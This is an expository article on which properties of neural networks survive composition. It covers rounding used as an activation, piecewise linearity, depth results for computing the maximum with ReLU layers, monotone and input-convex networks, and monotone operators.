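The network classified MNIST digits using 784 inputs, two layers of 512 units and 10 outputs, with no activation functions. In exact arithmetic, its 669,706 weights and biases could compute no more than the 7,850 of a single affine layer. But the network divided the first layer's outputs by $2^{125}$ and multiplied the final outputs by the same number. At this scale, any hidden value that would otherwise lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ becomes zero, so rounding works as an activation function.

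Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, treats the arithmetic as exact, so it cannot exploit the rounding. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score better.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with tiny hidden values | over 99% | 96.7% |

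OpenAI attributes the improvement to the rounding. The post does not report a run of evolution strategies with hidden values of ordinary size, which would show how much of the improvement came from the training method. But the example does show why a proof that a property survives composition applies to a running network only up to rounding error, which is usually tiny but which a network can be trained to use.

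### One ReLU between the layers

With a ReLU between $A_1$ and $A_2$, the input $(1,1)$ still gives $(3,10)$, because both hidden values are positive. But $(-1,-1)$ gives the hidden values $(-3,-1)$, which ReLU turns into zeros, so the output is $(0,0)$. A linear map would have given $(-3,-10)$.

The network is still linear on each region where the same units are switched on. There, ReLU multiplies each hidden value by a fixed 1 or 0, so the layers collapse as before. Where both units are on, the network multiplies by $A_2A_1$. Where only the first is on, it multiplies by

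$$A_2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two units have four on-off patterns, so this network has four regions.

Piecewise linearity survives composition. If $f$ and $g$ are piecewise linear, we can divide each region of $f$ according to which piece of $g$ receives its outputs. On each resulting region, $g\circ f$ is one affine map followed by another. No set of relations, each with finitely many places, defines piecewise linearity, for the same reason that none defines continuity.

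The number of pieces can grow quickly, however. For functions of one variable, composing a function that has $p$ pieces with one that has $q$ can give up to $pq$ pieces. The *tent map* reaches this limit. On the interval from 0 to 1 it is

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$ and then falls back to 0. Each half of the interval covers all values from 0 to 1, so applying $T$ before another function draws that function's graph twice, each at half the width and the second one mirrored. $T(T(x))$ therefore has two peaks, at $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, and four pieces. Composing $L$ copies gives $2^L$ pieces with slopes of $2^L$ and $-2^L$.

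A network needs only two units per hidden layer for this, because the affine map at the end of one copy merges with the one at the start of the next. Ten hidden layers with 20 units in total produce 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units for the same function, because each unit adds at most one fold. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) describes Guido Montúfar's result that, for functions of several variables, the possible number of pieces grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

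In *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, Safran (2026) credits Matus Telgarsky with using the number of pieces along a line to prove that depth helps. Safran also points out that the Lipschitz constants of such examples grow exponentially with depth. This is a weakness because there is considerable evidence that networks have difficulty learning functions that oscillate so much.

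### Two hidden layers are enough

By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any accuracy, if the layer is wide enough. But it cannot compute every piecewise linear function exactly. The function $\max(0,x,y)$, for example, has folds along three half-lines that meet at the origin. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit folds along a whole line, with the same change in slope everywhere on it, so no fold can end at the origin.

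*Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that two hidden ReLU layers can compute every piecewise linear function exactly, so every ReLU network, however deep, has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers.

The proof only has to deal with the maximum function. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every piecewise linear function of $n$ variables has the form

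$$f(x)=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\max\nolimits_{n+1}(A_i(x)),$$

where $\max_{n+1}$ is the maximum of $n+1$ numbers, each $A_i$ is an affine map and each sign $\sigma_i$ is $1$ or $-1$. A network can compute all the maxima side by side. The maps $A_i$ merge into its first layer and the signs into its output layer, so $f$ needs no more hidden layers than the maximum does.

The maximum of two numbers takes one hidden layer, because $\max(s,t)=t+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$ and, as shown earlier, a pair of ReLU units can pass $t$ on unchanged. Repeatedly taking maxima in pairs gives the maximum of $n$ numbers with $\log_2 n$ hidden layers, rounded up. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no network could use fewer. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved this with a network that computes the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers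 instead of three. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* used a computer search to extend this to twelve numbers, and conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice. Brunck and colleagues then proved that conjecture. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a construction for six numbers that a reader can check without a computer.

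### How subtraction saves layers

Adding maxima without subtracting any gives only convex functions. Subtraction allows nonconvex functions, such as $\min(x,1)=x+1-\max(x,1)$. It also reduces the depth needed to compute the maximum, even though the maximum is convex.

Bakaev and colleagues' formula for five numbers is half of a signed sum of nine terms. Each term is the maximum of $2x_5$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_3+x_4$ and the additional entries in this table. The last column gives the values for the input $(5,1,2,0,3)$.

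| Sign | Term | Additional entries | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | $P_1$ | $2x_1,\ x_1+x_3,\ x_1+x_4$ | 10 |
| + | $P_2$ | $2x_2,\ x_2+x_3,\ x_2+x_4$ | 6 |
| + | $P_3$ | $2x_3,\ x_1+x_3,\ x_2+x_3$ | 7 |
| + | $P_4$ | $2x_4,\ x_1+x_4,\ x_2+x_4$ | 6 |
| + | $Q$ | none | 6 |
| − | $R_{13}$ | $x_1+x_3$ | 7 |
| − | $R_{14}$ | $x_1+x_4$ | 6 |
| − | $R_{23}$ | $x_2+x_3$ | 6 |
| − | $R_{24}$ | $x_2+x_4$ | 6 |

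The positive terms add up to 35 and the negative ones to 25, and half the difference is 5, the largest input. Whenever $x_1$ is the largest, $P_1$ equals $2x_1$ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs. By symmetry, the same happens for $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. If $x_5$ is the largest, all nine terms equal $2x_5$, so subtracting the four negative terms from the five positive ones leaves $2x_5$.

Each term takes only two hidden layers. For $P_1$, the first hidden layer computes three maxima,

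$$u=\max(x_1+x_2,\;2x_5),\qquad v=\max(x_3,x_1),\qquad w=\max(x_4,x_1),$$

and the second computes $P_1=\max(u,\;v+w)$.

The general proof uses a similar building block, the maximum of one linear function and a sum of pairwise maxima. Brunck and colleagues add and subtract $n!\,2^{n-2}$ of these blocks and divide by $n!$. The result differs from the maximum of $n$ numbers only by a combination of maxima of at most $n-1$ linear functions. By induction, two hidden layers can also compute these maxima. AI models contributed substantially to the mathematics, and Claude Code translated this proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second proof in the paper uses homological algebra.

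The method depends on cancellation, so it doesn't carry over to networks that cannot subtract. Bakaev and colleagues note that some convex functions of four variables require arbitrarily deep input-convex networks.

### The price in width and precision

The theorem places no limit on width. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit construction for the maximum of $n$ numbers. For ten numbers, it uses 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. Comparing the numbers in pairs, as in a tournament, takes four hidden layers but only 31 units in total. Zimmermann found no lower bound on the width of the second layer that grows with $n$, so much smaller networks with two hidden layers may exist.

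Safran proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a layer of at least about $n^2/8$ units to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers. With three hidden layers, the lower bound for very large $n$ is $0.1\,n^{4/3}$. Unlike the tent map examples, this result shows an advantage of depth for a function whose Lipschitz constant stays at 1 as $n$ grows.

The theorem also requires fractional weights. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that the original conjecture is true for integer weights. Cheng (2026) shows in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, but not the maximum itself. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple they can compute is either two or six times the maximum.

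*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* notes that two hidden layers also cannot compute the maximum of ten numbers if all the weights have finitely many decimal digits. Every floating-point number has finitely many binary digits, and therefore finitely many decimal digits, so a computer that stores the weights in this format can only approximate the two-layer network for ten numbers, even if it does all later calculations exactly. The tournament of pairs needs only the weights $1$, $-1$ and $0$, which a computer can store exactly.

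## How does monotonicity pass through a network, and what does it cost?

Non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations make a network monotone at any depth, whatever its biases, as shown earlier by induction over layers. This also follows from the network's slopes. The slope of the output with respect to one input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. In such a network none of these factors is negative, so the slope is not negative either.

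*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces this design back to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. Training usually adjusts unrestricted numbers, which the network converts into non-negative weights, for example by squaring them or, as in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026), by taking their absolute values. Another approach leaves the weights unrestricted and adds a penalty during training wherever the output falls as an input rises. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that such penalties usually apply only at the data points, so they don't guarantee monotonicity elsewhere.

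### Decreasing layers and selected inputs

A layer with non-positive weights and a non-decreasing activation reverses order. Two such layers reverse it twice, so together they preserve it. In general, a chain of increasing and decreasing layers is increasing if the number of decreasing layers is even, and decreasing if it is odd. For example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has two weights of $-1$, but it equals $\min(x,1)$, which never decreases.

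Many applications need monotonicity in only some of the inputs. A credit score should not fall as income rises, but it may rise and fall with age. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, uses a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana that gives each input its own rule in the first layer. Weights on an input are non-negative if the output should rise with it, non-positive if the output should fall, and unrestricted otherwise. All later weights are non-negative. In the network

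$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2),$$

for example, the output never decreases in $x_1$, but as $x_2$ rises it falls until $x_2=0$ and then rises.

The unrestricted inputs $z$ can also pass through a separate, ordinary network $g$. If $M$ is monotone, then $M(x,g(z))$ is monotone in $x$ for every fixed $z$, whatever $g$ computes.

### ReLU networks and the square root

Monotone ReLU networks compute only convex functions, so they cannot approximate every monotone function. Mikulincer and Reichman give the square root as an example in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*. No monotone ReLU network, however large, approximates $\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$ with an error below $\tfrac18$.

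To see where this number comes from, suppose that a convex function $N$ is always within $c$ of $\sqrt x$. Then $N(0)\le c$ and $N(1)\le 1+c$. The point $\tfrac14$ is a weighted average of 0 and 1, so convexity gives

$$N(\tfrac14)\le\tfrac34N(0)+\tfrac14N(1)\le\tfrac14+c .$$

But $\sqrt{1/4}=\tfrac12$, so $N(\tfrac14)$ must be at least $\tfrac12-c$. Both conditions can hold only if $c\ge\tfrac18$. The straight line $x+\tfrac18$ has an error of exactly $\tfrac18$, so no monotone ReLU network can approximate this function better than a network without hidden layers.

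### ReLU networks and the maximum

Monotone ReLU networks cannot approximate the maximum of two numbers, even though it is both monotone and convex. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing that the gradients of such networks are also monotone, meaning that if $x\le y$ in every coordinate, the slope in each coordinate direction is at least as large at $y$ as at $x$.

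The reason is that raising the inputs of a monotone network can switch ReLU units on but never off. Each slope is a sum of nonnegative contributions from the paths whose units are all on, so switching on more units can never reduce it. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, for example, the slope in $x_1$ is 1 at $(\tfrac12,0)$, where only the first unit is on, and 2 at $(\tfrac12,1)$, where both are on.

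The maximum behaves differently. At $(\tfrac12,0)$ it equals $x_1$, so its slope in $x_1$ is 1. At $(\tfrac12,1)$ it equals $x_2$, so that slope has fallen to 0. Comparing the corners of the unit square shows how large the error must be. Since slopes in $x_1$ cannot fall as $x_2$ rises, a monotone ReLU network $N$ satisfies

$$N(1,1)-N(0,1)\ \ge\ N(1,0)-N(0,0).$$

For the maximum, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. An error of at most $c$ at each corner can change each side by at most $2c$, so $4c\ge1$ and the error is at least $\tfrac14$ at some corner. The affine function $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac14$ has a maximum error of exactly $\tfrac14$, so hidden layers again do not reduce the maximum error. Bakaev and colleagues prove that the average error over the square also stays above a fixed positive number, whatever the depth and width.

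The usual formula $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ avoids the problem with a single negative weight, which makes its unit switch off as $x_2$ rises.

Monotonicity, convexity and ordered gradients still do not fully describe what monotone ReLU networks can compute. Consider piecewise linear functions that scale with their inputs, so that doubling every input doubles the output. For two inputs, Bakaev and colleagues show that the three properties are sufficient, and that two hidden layers are enough. For three inputs, the function

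$$\max(0,\;x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1+x_2,\;x_1+x_2+x_3)$$

has all three properties, but no monotone ReLU network computes it. A complete description is an open problem.

### Threshold units

The convexity comes from ReLU, so a different activation can avoid it. A *threshold unit* outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Its activation is not convex, but it never decreases, so non-negative weights still make the network monotone.

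With unrestricted weights, one hidden layer of threshold units can fit any finite set of data points. With non-negative weights, it cannot fit every monotone data set. Mikulincer and Reichman use this example:

| Input | Required output |
|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | 0 |
| $(0,2)$ | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 |

None of these inputs is above another in every coordinate, so a monotone function can take any values at them. Now take a hidden unit that is on at $(1,1)$. It has non-negative weights $w_1,w_2$ and a threshold $t$ with $w_1+w_2\ge t$. If $w_1\ge w_2$, then $2w_1\ge w_1+w_2\ge t$, so the unit is also on at $(2,0)$. If $w_2\ge w_1$, it is on at $(0,2)$. Every unit that contributes to the output at $(1,1)$ therefore contributes at one of the other two points as well. If the output layer has no bias, it follows that

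$$N(2,0)+N(0,2)\ge N(1,1),$$

which contradicts the required values, because $0+0$ is less than 1.

Adding an output bias makes a difference for these three points, although Mikulincer and Reichman assume it doesn't. One unit that is on when $x_1\ge1$ and another that is on when $x_2\ge1$, with an output bias of $-1$, give the values 0, 0 and 1. Also requiring the output 0 at $(0,0)$ fixes the example. Units that are on at $(0,0)$ are on at all four points, so their total contribution is the same at each point, and it must cancel the bias because the output at $(0,0)$ is 0. The argument above then applies to the remaining units.

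A second hidden layer solves this repaired example. It needs only one unit, which is on when both first-layer units are on.

### Three hidden layers suffice

Mikulincer and Reichman prove that three hidden layers of threshold units with non-negative weights can fit every monotone data set. Number the data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ so that their values $y_1,\dots,y_n$ never decrease, and give points with equal values an order in which no point comes before one that lies below it. The network then works as follows:

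1. Each unit in the first hidden layer compares one coordinate of the input with the same coordinate of one data point. With $d$ coordinates, this takes $dn$ units.
2. Unit $i$ in the second layer is on if all $d$ comparisons with $x_i$ succeed, which means that the input is at or above $x_i$.
3. Unit $i$ in the third layer is on if the input is at or above at least one of $x_i,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n$.
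4. The output starts at $y_1$ and adds $y_i-y_{i-1}$ for each third-layer unit from the second onwards that is on. These weights are non-negative because of the numbering.

If $x_k$ is the last data point at or below the input, the third-layer units 1 to $k$ are on, and the increments add up to $y_k$. The output is therefore the largest value among the data points at or below the input. In the repaired example, the input $(1.5,1.2)$ is above $(1,1)$, so it gets the output 1. The input $(2,0.5)$ is above only $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, so it gets 0.

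This also gives a universal approximator for continuous monotone functions. The network $N$ interpolates the values of such a function $f$ on a fine grid. Any input $x$ lies in a small grid box with lowest corner $x_-$ and highest corner $x_+$. Both $f$ and $N$ are monotone and agree at the corners, so $f(x)$ and $N(x)$ both lie between $f(x_-)$ and $f(x_+)$. The error is at most $f(x_+) - f(x_-)$, which a finer grid makes as small as desired. The previous best construction, by Daniels and Velikova, used as many hidden layers as inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether two hidden layers are enough.

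The width is a more serious limit. For a function on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant $L$ and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the construction uses about

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

units. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 800 units for two inputs and about $10^{16}$ for ten.

A monotone threshold network also needs more units to fit data than an unrestricted one. Suppose $n$ data points form a rising sequence and all have different values. As the input moves up the sequence, first-layer units can only switch on, and at least one must switch on at each step, or two points would give the same output. The first layer therefore needs at least $n-1$ units. In unrestricted threshold networks, the number of units needed to fit $n$ well-separated points grows only like $\sqrt n$.

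### Universal approximation with ReLU

Threshold units are hard to train because their slope is 0 wherever it is defined. Designers have often used smooth, bounded activations such as the sigmoid instead, but Sartor and colleagues note that these have very small slopes over much of their range. A network of bounded units also has a bounded output, so it cannot continue a rising trend beyond the data.

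Sartor and colleagues show that ReLU is sufficient if the network alternates it with its mirror image,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}'(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=\min(0,x).$$

Both functions are non-decreasing. ReLU *saturates*, meaning that it levels off, on the left, and $\mathrm{ReLU}'$ saturates on the right. Using one after the other gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}'(\alpha x-\tfrac12)+1\big),$$

which is 0 for low inputs, 1 for high inputs and a ramp of slope $\alpha$ in between. For large $\alpha$ it is close to a threshold unit.

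Replacing every threshold unit with such a pair would add layers, but Sartor and colleagues construct a network with only three hidden layers, the same number as Mikulincer and Reichman's. We number the data points by value, as before. If $i<j$, then $x_j$ is larger than $x_i$ in at least one coordinate, so some weighted sum with non-negative weights is larger at $x_j$ than at $x_i$.

1. For each such pair, a ReLU unit with very large weights is 0 at $x_i$ and very large at $x_j$.
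2. A $\mathrm{ReLU}'$ unit for each $x_i$ adds the units that separate $x_i$ from all later points, with a bias of $-1$. It is $-1$ where all of them are 0, and 0 where any of them is large. It is therefore $-1$ at $x_i$ and 0 at every later point.
3. A ReLU unit for each $x_i$ adds the second-layer units of all earlier points, with a bias of 1. It is 0 at the earlier points and 1 at $x_i$ and all later ones.

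The output layer again adds the increments $y_i-y_{i-1}$.

The network can also use ordinary ReLU everywhere if all its weights are non-positive. For matrices $V$ and $W$ without negative entries,

$$-V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-Wx+b)=V\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(Wx-b),$$

so changing the signs of two successive weight matrices has the same effect as reflecting the activation between them. A network with three hidden layers has four weight matrices. If all four are non-positive, the network is monotone by the sign rule, and changing the signs in pairs turns its activations into $\mathrm{ReLU}'$, ReLU and $\mathrm{ReLU}'$. Non-positive weights therefore make ReLU networks universal approximators for monotone functions, although non-negative weights do not.

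Such a network can be difficult to start training. If the inputs are positive and the biases are 0, every first-layer unit outputs 0 and has no slope. Sartor and colleagues therefore leave the weights unrestricted and split each matrix into its positive part $W^+$ and its negative part $W^-$. A layer then computes

$$W^+\sigma(x)+W^-\sigma(-x)+b .$$

The first term is non-decreasing because its weights are non-negative. The second term is also non-decreasing, because $\sigma(-x)$ is non-increasing and the non-positive weights reverse it.

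They tested the design on five data sets, each with only some monotone inputs:

| Data set and measure | Monotone inputs | Non-negative weights with sigmoid | Best other method | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 4 of 13 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan Defaulter, accuracy | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Heart Disease, accuracy | 2 of 13 | 89% | 90% | 94% |
| Blog Feedback, error | 8 of 280 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
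| AutoMPG, error | 3 of 7 | 10.31 | 7.44 | 7.34 |

The new design matches or beats the others on every dataset, but it clearly beats the best alternative only on Heart Disease. Sigmoid units can approximate threshold units, so the simplest method is also universal with enough layers. Its larger errors on AutoMPG may therefore come from training rather than from an inability to represent the right function.

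A universal monotone network is also useful for proving that a system is safe. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, consider systems in which a higher state now leads to a higher state later, as when more cars on a road now mean more cars there in a minute. They train a network as a *barrier certificate*, a function that is below a chosen level at the starting states, above it at the unsafe states, and never rises past it as the system runs. If every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, a safe system always has a monotone certificate. The order lets them check a whole region of states by checking finitely many points on its boundary. With this method they certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables.

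### Some monotone functions need exponentially larger networks

Mikulincer and Reichman prove that an unrestricted threshold network can approximate some monotone functions of $d$ inputs with a number of units polynomial in $d$, while a monotone threshold network needs exponentially many units to approximate the same functions with error below $\tfrac12$.

The result comes from the study of *monotone circuits*, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Every monotone Boolean function except the two constants has such a circuit, but the circuit may be very large. One example is the perfect matching function, whose inputs encode which edges a graph has and whose output is 1 if some of these edges pair up all the vertices. Adding an edge never destroys a matching, so the function is monotone. Circuits with NOT gates can compute it in polynomial size, but Alexander Razborov proved in 1985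 that monotone circuits for it need more gates than any polynomial in the number of vertices. In 1988 Éva Tardos found another monotone function for which the gap is exponential.

For matching itself, the size of the gap remained uncertain for decades. *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) still reported that an exponential lower bound might not hold. *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (2025) then proved one. NOT gates can therefore make a circuit exponentially smaller even when the function it computes is monotone.

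Mikulincer and Reichman transfer Tardos's result to networks by showing that a monotone network of less than exponential size would give a monotone circuit that Tardos's theorem rules out. For inputs of 0 and 1, Tardos's function has whole-number values, so rounding the output of a network with an error below $\tfrac12$ gives the exact value. A polynomial number of AND and OR gates can compute each threshold unit that has non-negative weights.

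They then extend the function to inputs between 0 and 1 by treating each input as the probability that an edge is present. The output is the function's average value over the resulting random graphs. It is still monotone, because making an edge more likely cannot lower the average. An unrestricted network can estimate this average by computing the function on polynomially many sample graphs. It needs no source of randomness, because some fixed list of random bits works for every input and can be built into the network.

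The proof covers only threshold networks, and Mikulincer and Reichman expect that a proof for sigmoid networks would require new ideas. *The Story of Sunflowers* (2025) explains that nobody has proved comparable lower bounds for circuits with NOT gates, and that doing so would resolve whether P equals NP.

### Some monotone functions need many more layers

Monotone ReLU networks can also need much greater depth, even for functions that they compute exactly. Bakaev and colleagues define

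$$m_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad m_n=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_n+m_{n-1}).$$

If $x_k$ is the net amount of water that flows into a tank in hour $k$, and the tank starts empty, then $m_n$ is the amount it holds after $n$ hours. For the flows $3$, $-5$ and $2$, the tank holds 3, then 0, then 2.

The formula uses $n$ hidden layers, and Bakaev and colleagues prove that no monotone ReLU network can compute the same function with fewer. Brunck and colleagues prove that two hidden layers suffice for every $n$ if the weights are unrestricted.

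The proof translates functions into shapes. Written as a maximum, the function for two hours is

$$m_2=\max(0,\;x_2,\;x_1+x_2).$$

The coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in its three terms are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which are the corners of a triangle. When two functions are added, the shape of the sum is formed by adding every point of one shape to every point of the other. Applying ReLU to a function adds the point 0 to its shape, along with the line segments from 0 to every point of the shape.

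The shape of $m_n$ is a *simplex*, the $n$-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. A simplex is a sum of other shapes only if each is a single point or a scaled and shifted copy of it, so the addition steps in a network cannot build it from anything simpler. Some ReLU must therefore add the corner 0 to a shape that contains the opposite face. That face is a shifted copy of the simplex for $m_{n-1}$, so the earlier layers must already be able to produce $m_{n-1}$. Repeating the argument shows that $m_n$ needs at least $n$ layers. The argument fails for unrestricted networks because subtraction can cancel shapes.

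### Monotone operators do not compose

In optimization and control theory, "monotone" often has another meaning. A map $F$ from vectors to vectors of the same length is a *monotone operator* if

$$\langle F(x)-F(x'),\;x-x'\rangle\ge0\quad\text{for all }x,x',$$

where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the inner product $a_1b_1+\dots+a_nb_n$. The change in the output never makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the change in the input. For functions of one variable this is the same as being non-decreasing, but with more variables the two meanings separate. Swapping two coordinates preserves order but is not a monotone operator, because it turns the difference $(1,-1)$ into $(-1,1)$, and their inner product is $-2$.

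A composition of monotone operators need not be a monotone operator. Rotating the plane by 60 degrees turns the difference between any two points by 60 degrees. The inner product of the original and rotated differences is $\cos 60^\circ=\tfrac12$ times the squared length, which is never negative, so the rotation is a monotone operator. Rotating twice turns each difference by 120 degrees, and the factor becomes $\cos 120^\circ=-\tfrac12$, so the composition is not a monotone operator. Order preservation does survive composition, because ordered outputs from one layer meet the next layer's condition on its inputs. The operator condition instead compares each output difference with the input difference that produced it, and the angles between them can add up from layer to layer.

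*Monotone one-port circuits* (2021) lists operations that do preserve monotone operators. For order-preserving maps, the results for chains and inverses are the other way round:

| Operation | Order-preserving maps | Monotone operators |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | preserved | can fail |
| Sum | preserved | preserved |
| Multiplication by a positive number | preserved | preserved |
| Inverse | can fail | preserved |

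The map $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1+x_2,x_2)$, for instance, preserves order, but its inverse $(x_1-x_2,x_2)$ does not.

A chain of monotone operators can still keep a weaker guarantee. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) uses *strongly* monotone layers, for which the inner product of the input difference and the output difference is at least $\mu\|x-x'\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$. Such a layer keeps any two points at least $\mu$ times their original distance apart. This bound survives composition, since two layers with constants $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ together keep points at least $\mu_1\mu_2$ times their original distance apart. Different inputs therefore always give different outputs, and the paper uses this to build networks that can be run backwards.

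Equations that contain a chain of monotone operators need specialized methods. In *Splitting Compositions of Monotone Operators*, Qu, Wu and Chaffey (2026) treat the output of the first operator as an additional unknown, so that each step of their algorithm can handle the operators separately. They prove that the algorithm converges for a family of rotations that no fixed change of the inner product makes monotone.

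## Why does convexity survive only together with monotonicity?

The functions $x^2$ and $(y-1)^2$ are both convex, but feeding the first into the second gives $(x^2-1)^2$, which is not. Its graph has two valleys with a hill between them:

| $x$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(x^2-1)^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A convex function that is 0 at $-1$ and $1$ can be at most 0 at the midpoint, but this composition is 1 there. Convexity fails because the outer function $(y-1)^2$ decreases as $y$ rises from 0 to 1.

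Designers want convex networks mainly because if no small step from a point lowers a convex function, that point is a minimum of the whole function. An algorithm that only moves downhill therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is only a local minimum.

### The composition rule

If $f$ is convex, and $g$ is both convex and non-decreasing, then $g(f(x))$ is convex. For any two points $x$ and $x'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

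$$g\big(f((1-t)x+tx')\big)\;\le\; g\big((1-t)f(x)+tf(x')\big)\;\le\;(1-t)\,g(f(x))+t\,g(f(x')).$$

The first inequality holds because $f$ is convex and $g$ is non-decreasing, and the second holds because $g$ is convex. If $f$ has several outputs, each must be convex, and $g$ must be non-decreasing in each of its inputs.

If $f$ is affine, the first inequality becomes an equality, so $g$ only has to be convex. It is also enough for a convex $g$ to be non-decreasing on the interval of values that $f$ can produce. For example, feeding $x^2$ into $y^2$ gives the convex function $x^4$, because $y^2$ decreases only for negative $y$ and $x^2$ is never negative.

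Convexity alone does not amount to preserving a relation, but being convex and non-decreasing does. The relation contains all lists $(x,y,z)$ with

$$z\le\tfrac12(x+y).$$

If $f$ is convex and non-decreasing, and this inequality holds in every coordinate, then

$$f(z)\le f\big(\tfrac12(x+y)\big)\le\tfrac12\big(f(x)+f(y)\big),$$

so $f$ preserves the relation. Conversely, suppose that $f$ preserves it. Setting $y=x$ shows that $z\le x$ implies $f(z)\le f(x)$, so $f$ is non-decreasing. Setting $z$ to the exact midpoint gives the convexity inequality for midpoints, and for a non-decreasing function this implies the inequality for all other weighted averages.

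The function $(y-1)^2$ fails this test. Applying $x^2$ to the inputs $-1$, $1$ and $0$ gives the list $(1,1,0)$, which is in the relation. Applying $(y-1)^2$ to that list then gives $(0,0,1)$, which is not.

### Building an input-convex network

A network whose layers all preserve this relation is convex, but it is also non-decreasing, so it cannot compute even $|x|$. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, removed this limitation by treating connections from the input differently from all others. Each hidden layer computes

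$$z_{i+1}=\sigma(W_iz_i+V_ix+b_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the output of the previous hidden layer and $x$ is the input of the whole network. The first hidden layer has no $W_i$, and the output layer has the same form, usually without an activation. In this notation, the conditions given earlier apply to $W_i$, which must be non-negative, and to $\sigma$, which must be convex and non-decreasing. $V_i$ and $b_i$ are free.

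The weights in $V_i$ can have any sign because an affine map sends the average of two inputs to the average of their outputs. After the first activation, this equality becomes an inequality, which a negative weight on a hidden value could reverse. Adding $V_ix$ preserves the inequality because it adds the same amount to both sides.

The first activation receives only affine functions of the input, so it must be convex but may decrease. The conditions in *Scalable Computations of Wasserstein Barycenter via Input Convex Neural Networks* (2020) reflect this. The absolute value would work in the first hidden layer, but using it in the second could produce $\big||x|-1\big|$, which has two separate minima and so is not convex.

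An ordinary ReLU network can carry an input $x$ through a hidden layer as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but this uses a weight of $-1$ on a hidden value. An input-convex network requires these weights to be non-negative, so it uses the direct connections to supply $x$ to any later layer that needs it.

The network is convex in its input, not in its weights, so training can still end in a poor local minimum. Convexity helps after training, when someone searches for the input with the lowest output. Amos and colleagues use this search to make predictions. Their network takes a question $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, and outputs a number that is low if $y$ fits $x$. The prediction is the $y$ with the lowest output.

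If a network only has to be convex in $y$, an ordinary subnetwork can process $x$ with weights of any sign. The subnetwork's outputs can be added as terms in the convex part. They can also multiply the convex part's hidden values, as long as the multipliers are non-negative.

### Minimizing the network with a linear program

For ReLU activations, the search for the best input is a linear program, meaning that it minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Liu, Hu and Peng (2026), in *SOC-ICNN*, prove that the network's output is itself the solution of such a program. For example, $|x|=-x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is the smallest value of

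$$-x+2z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad z\ge x,\quad z\ge0 .$$

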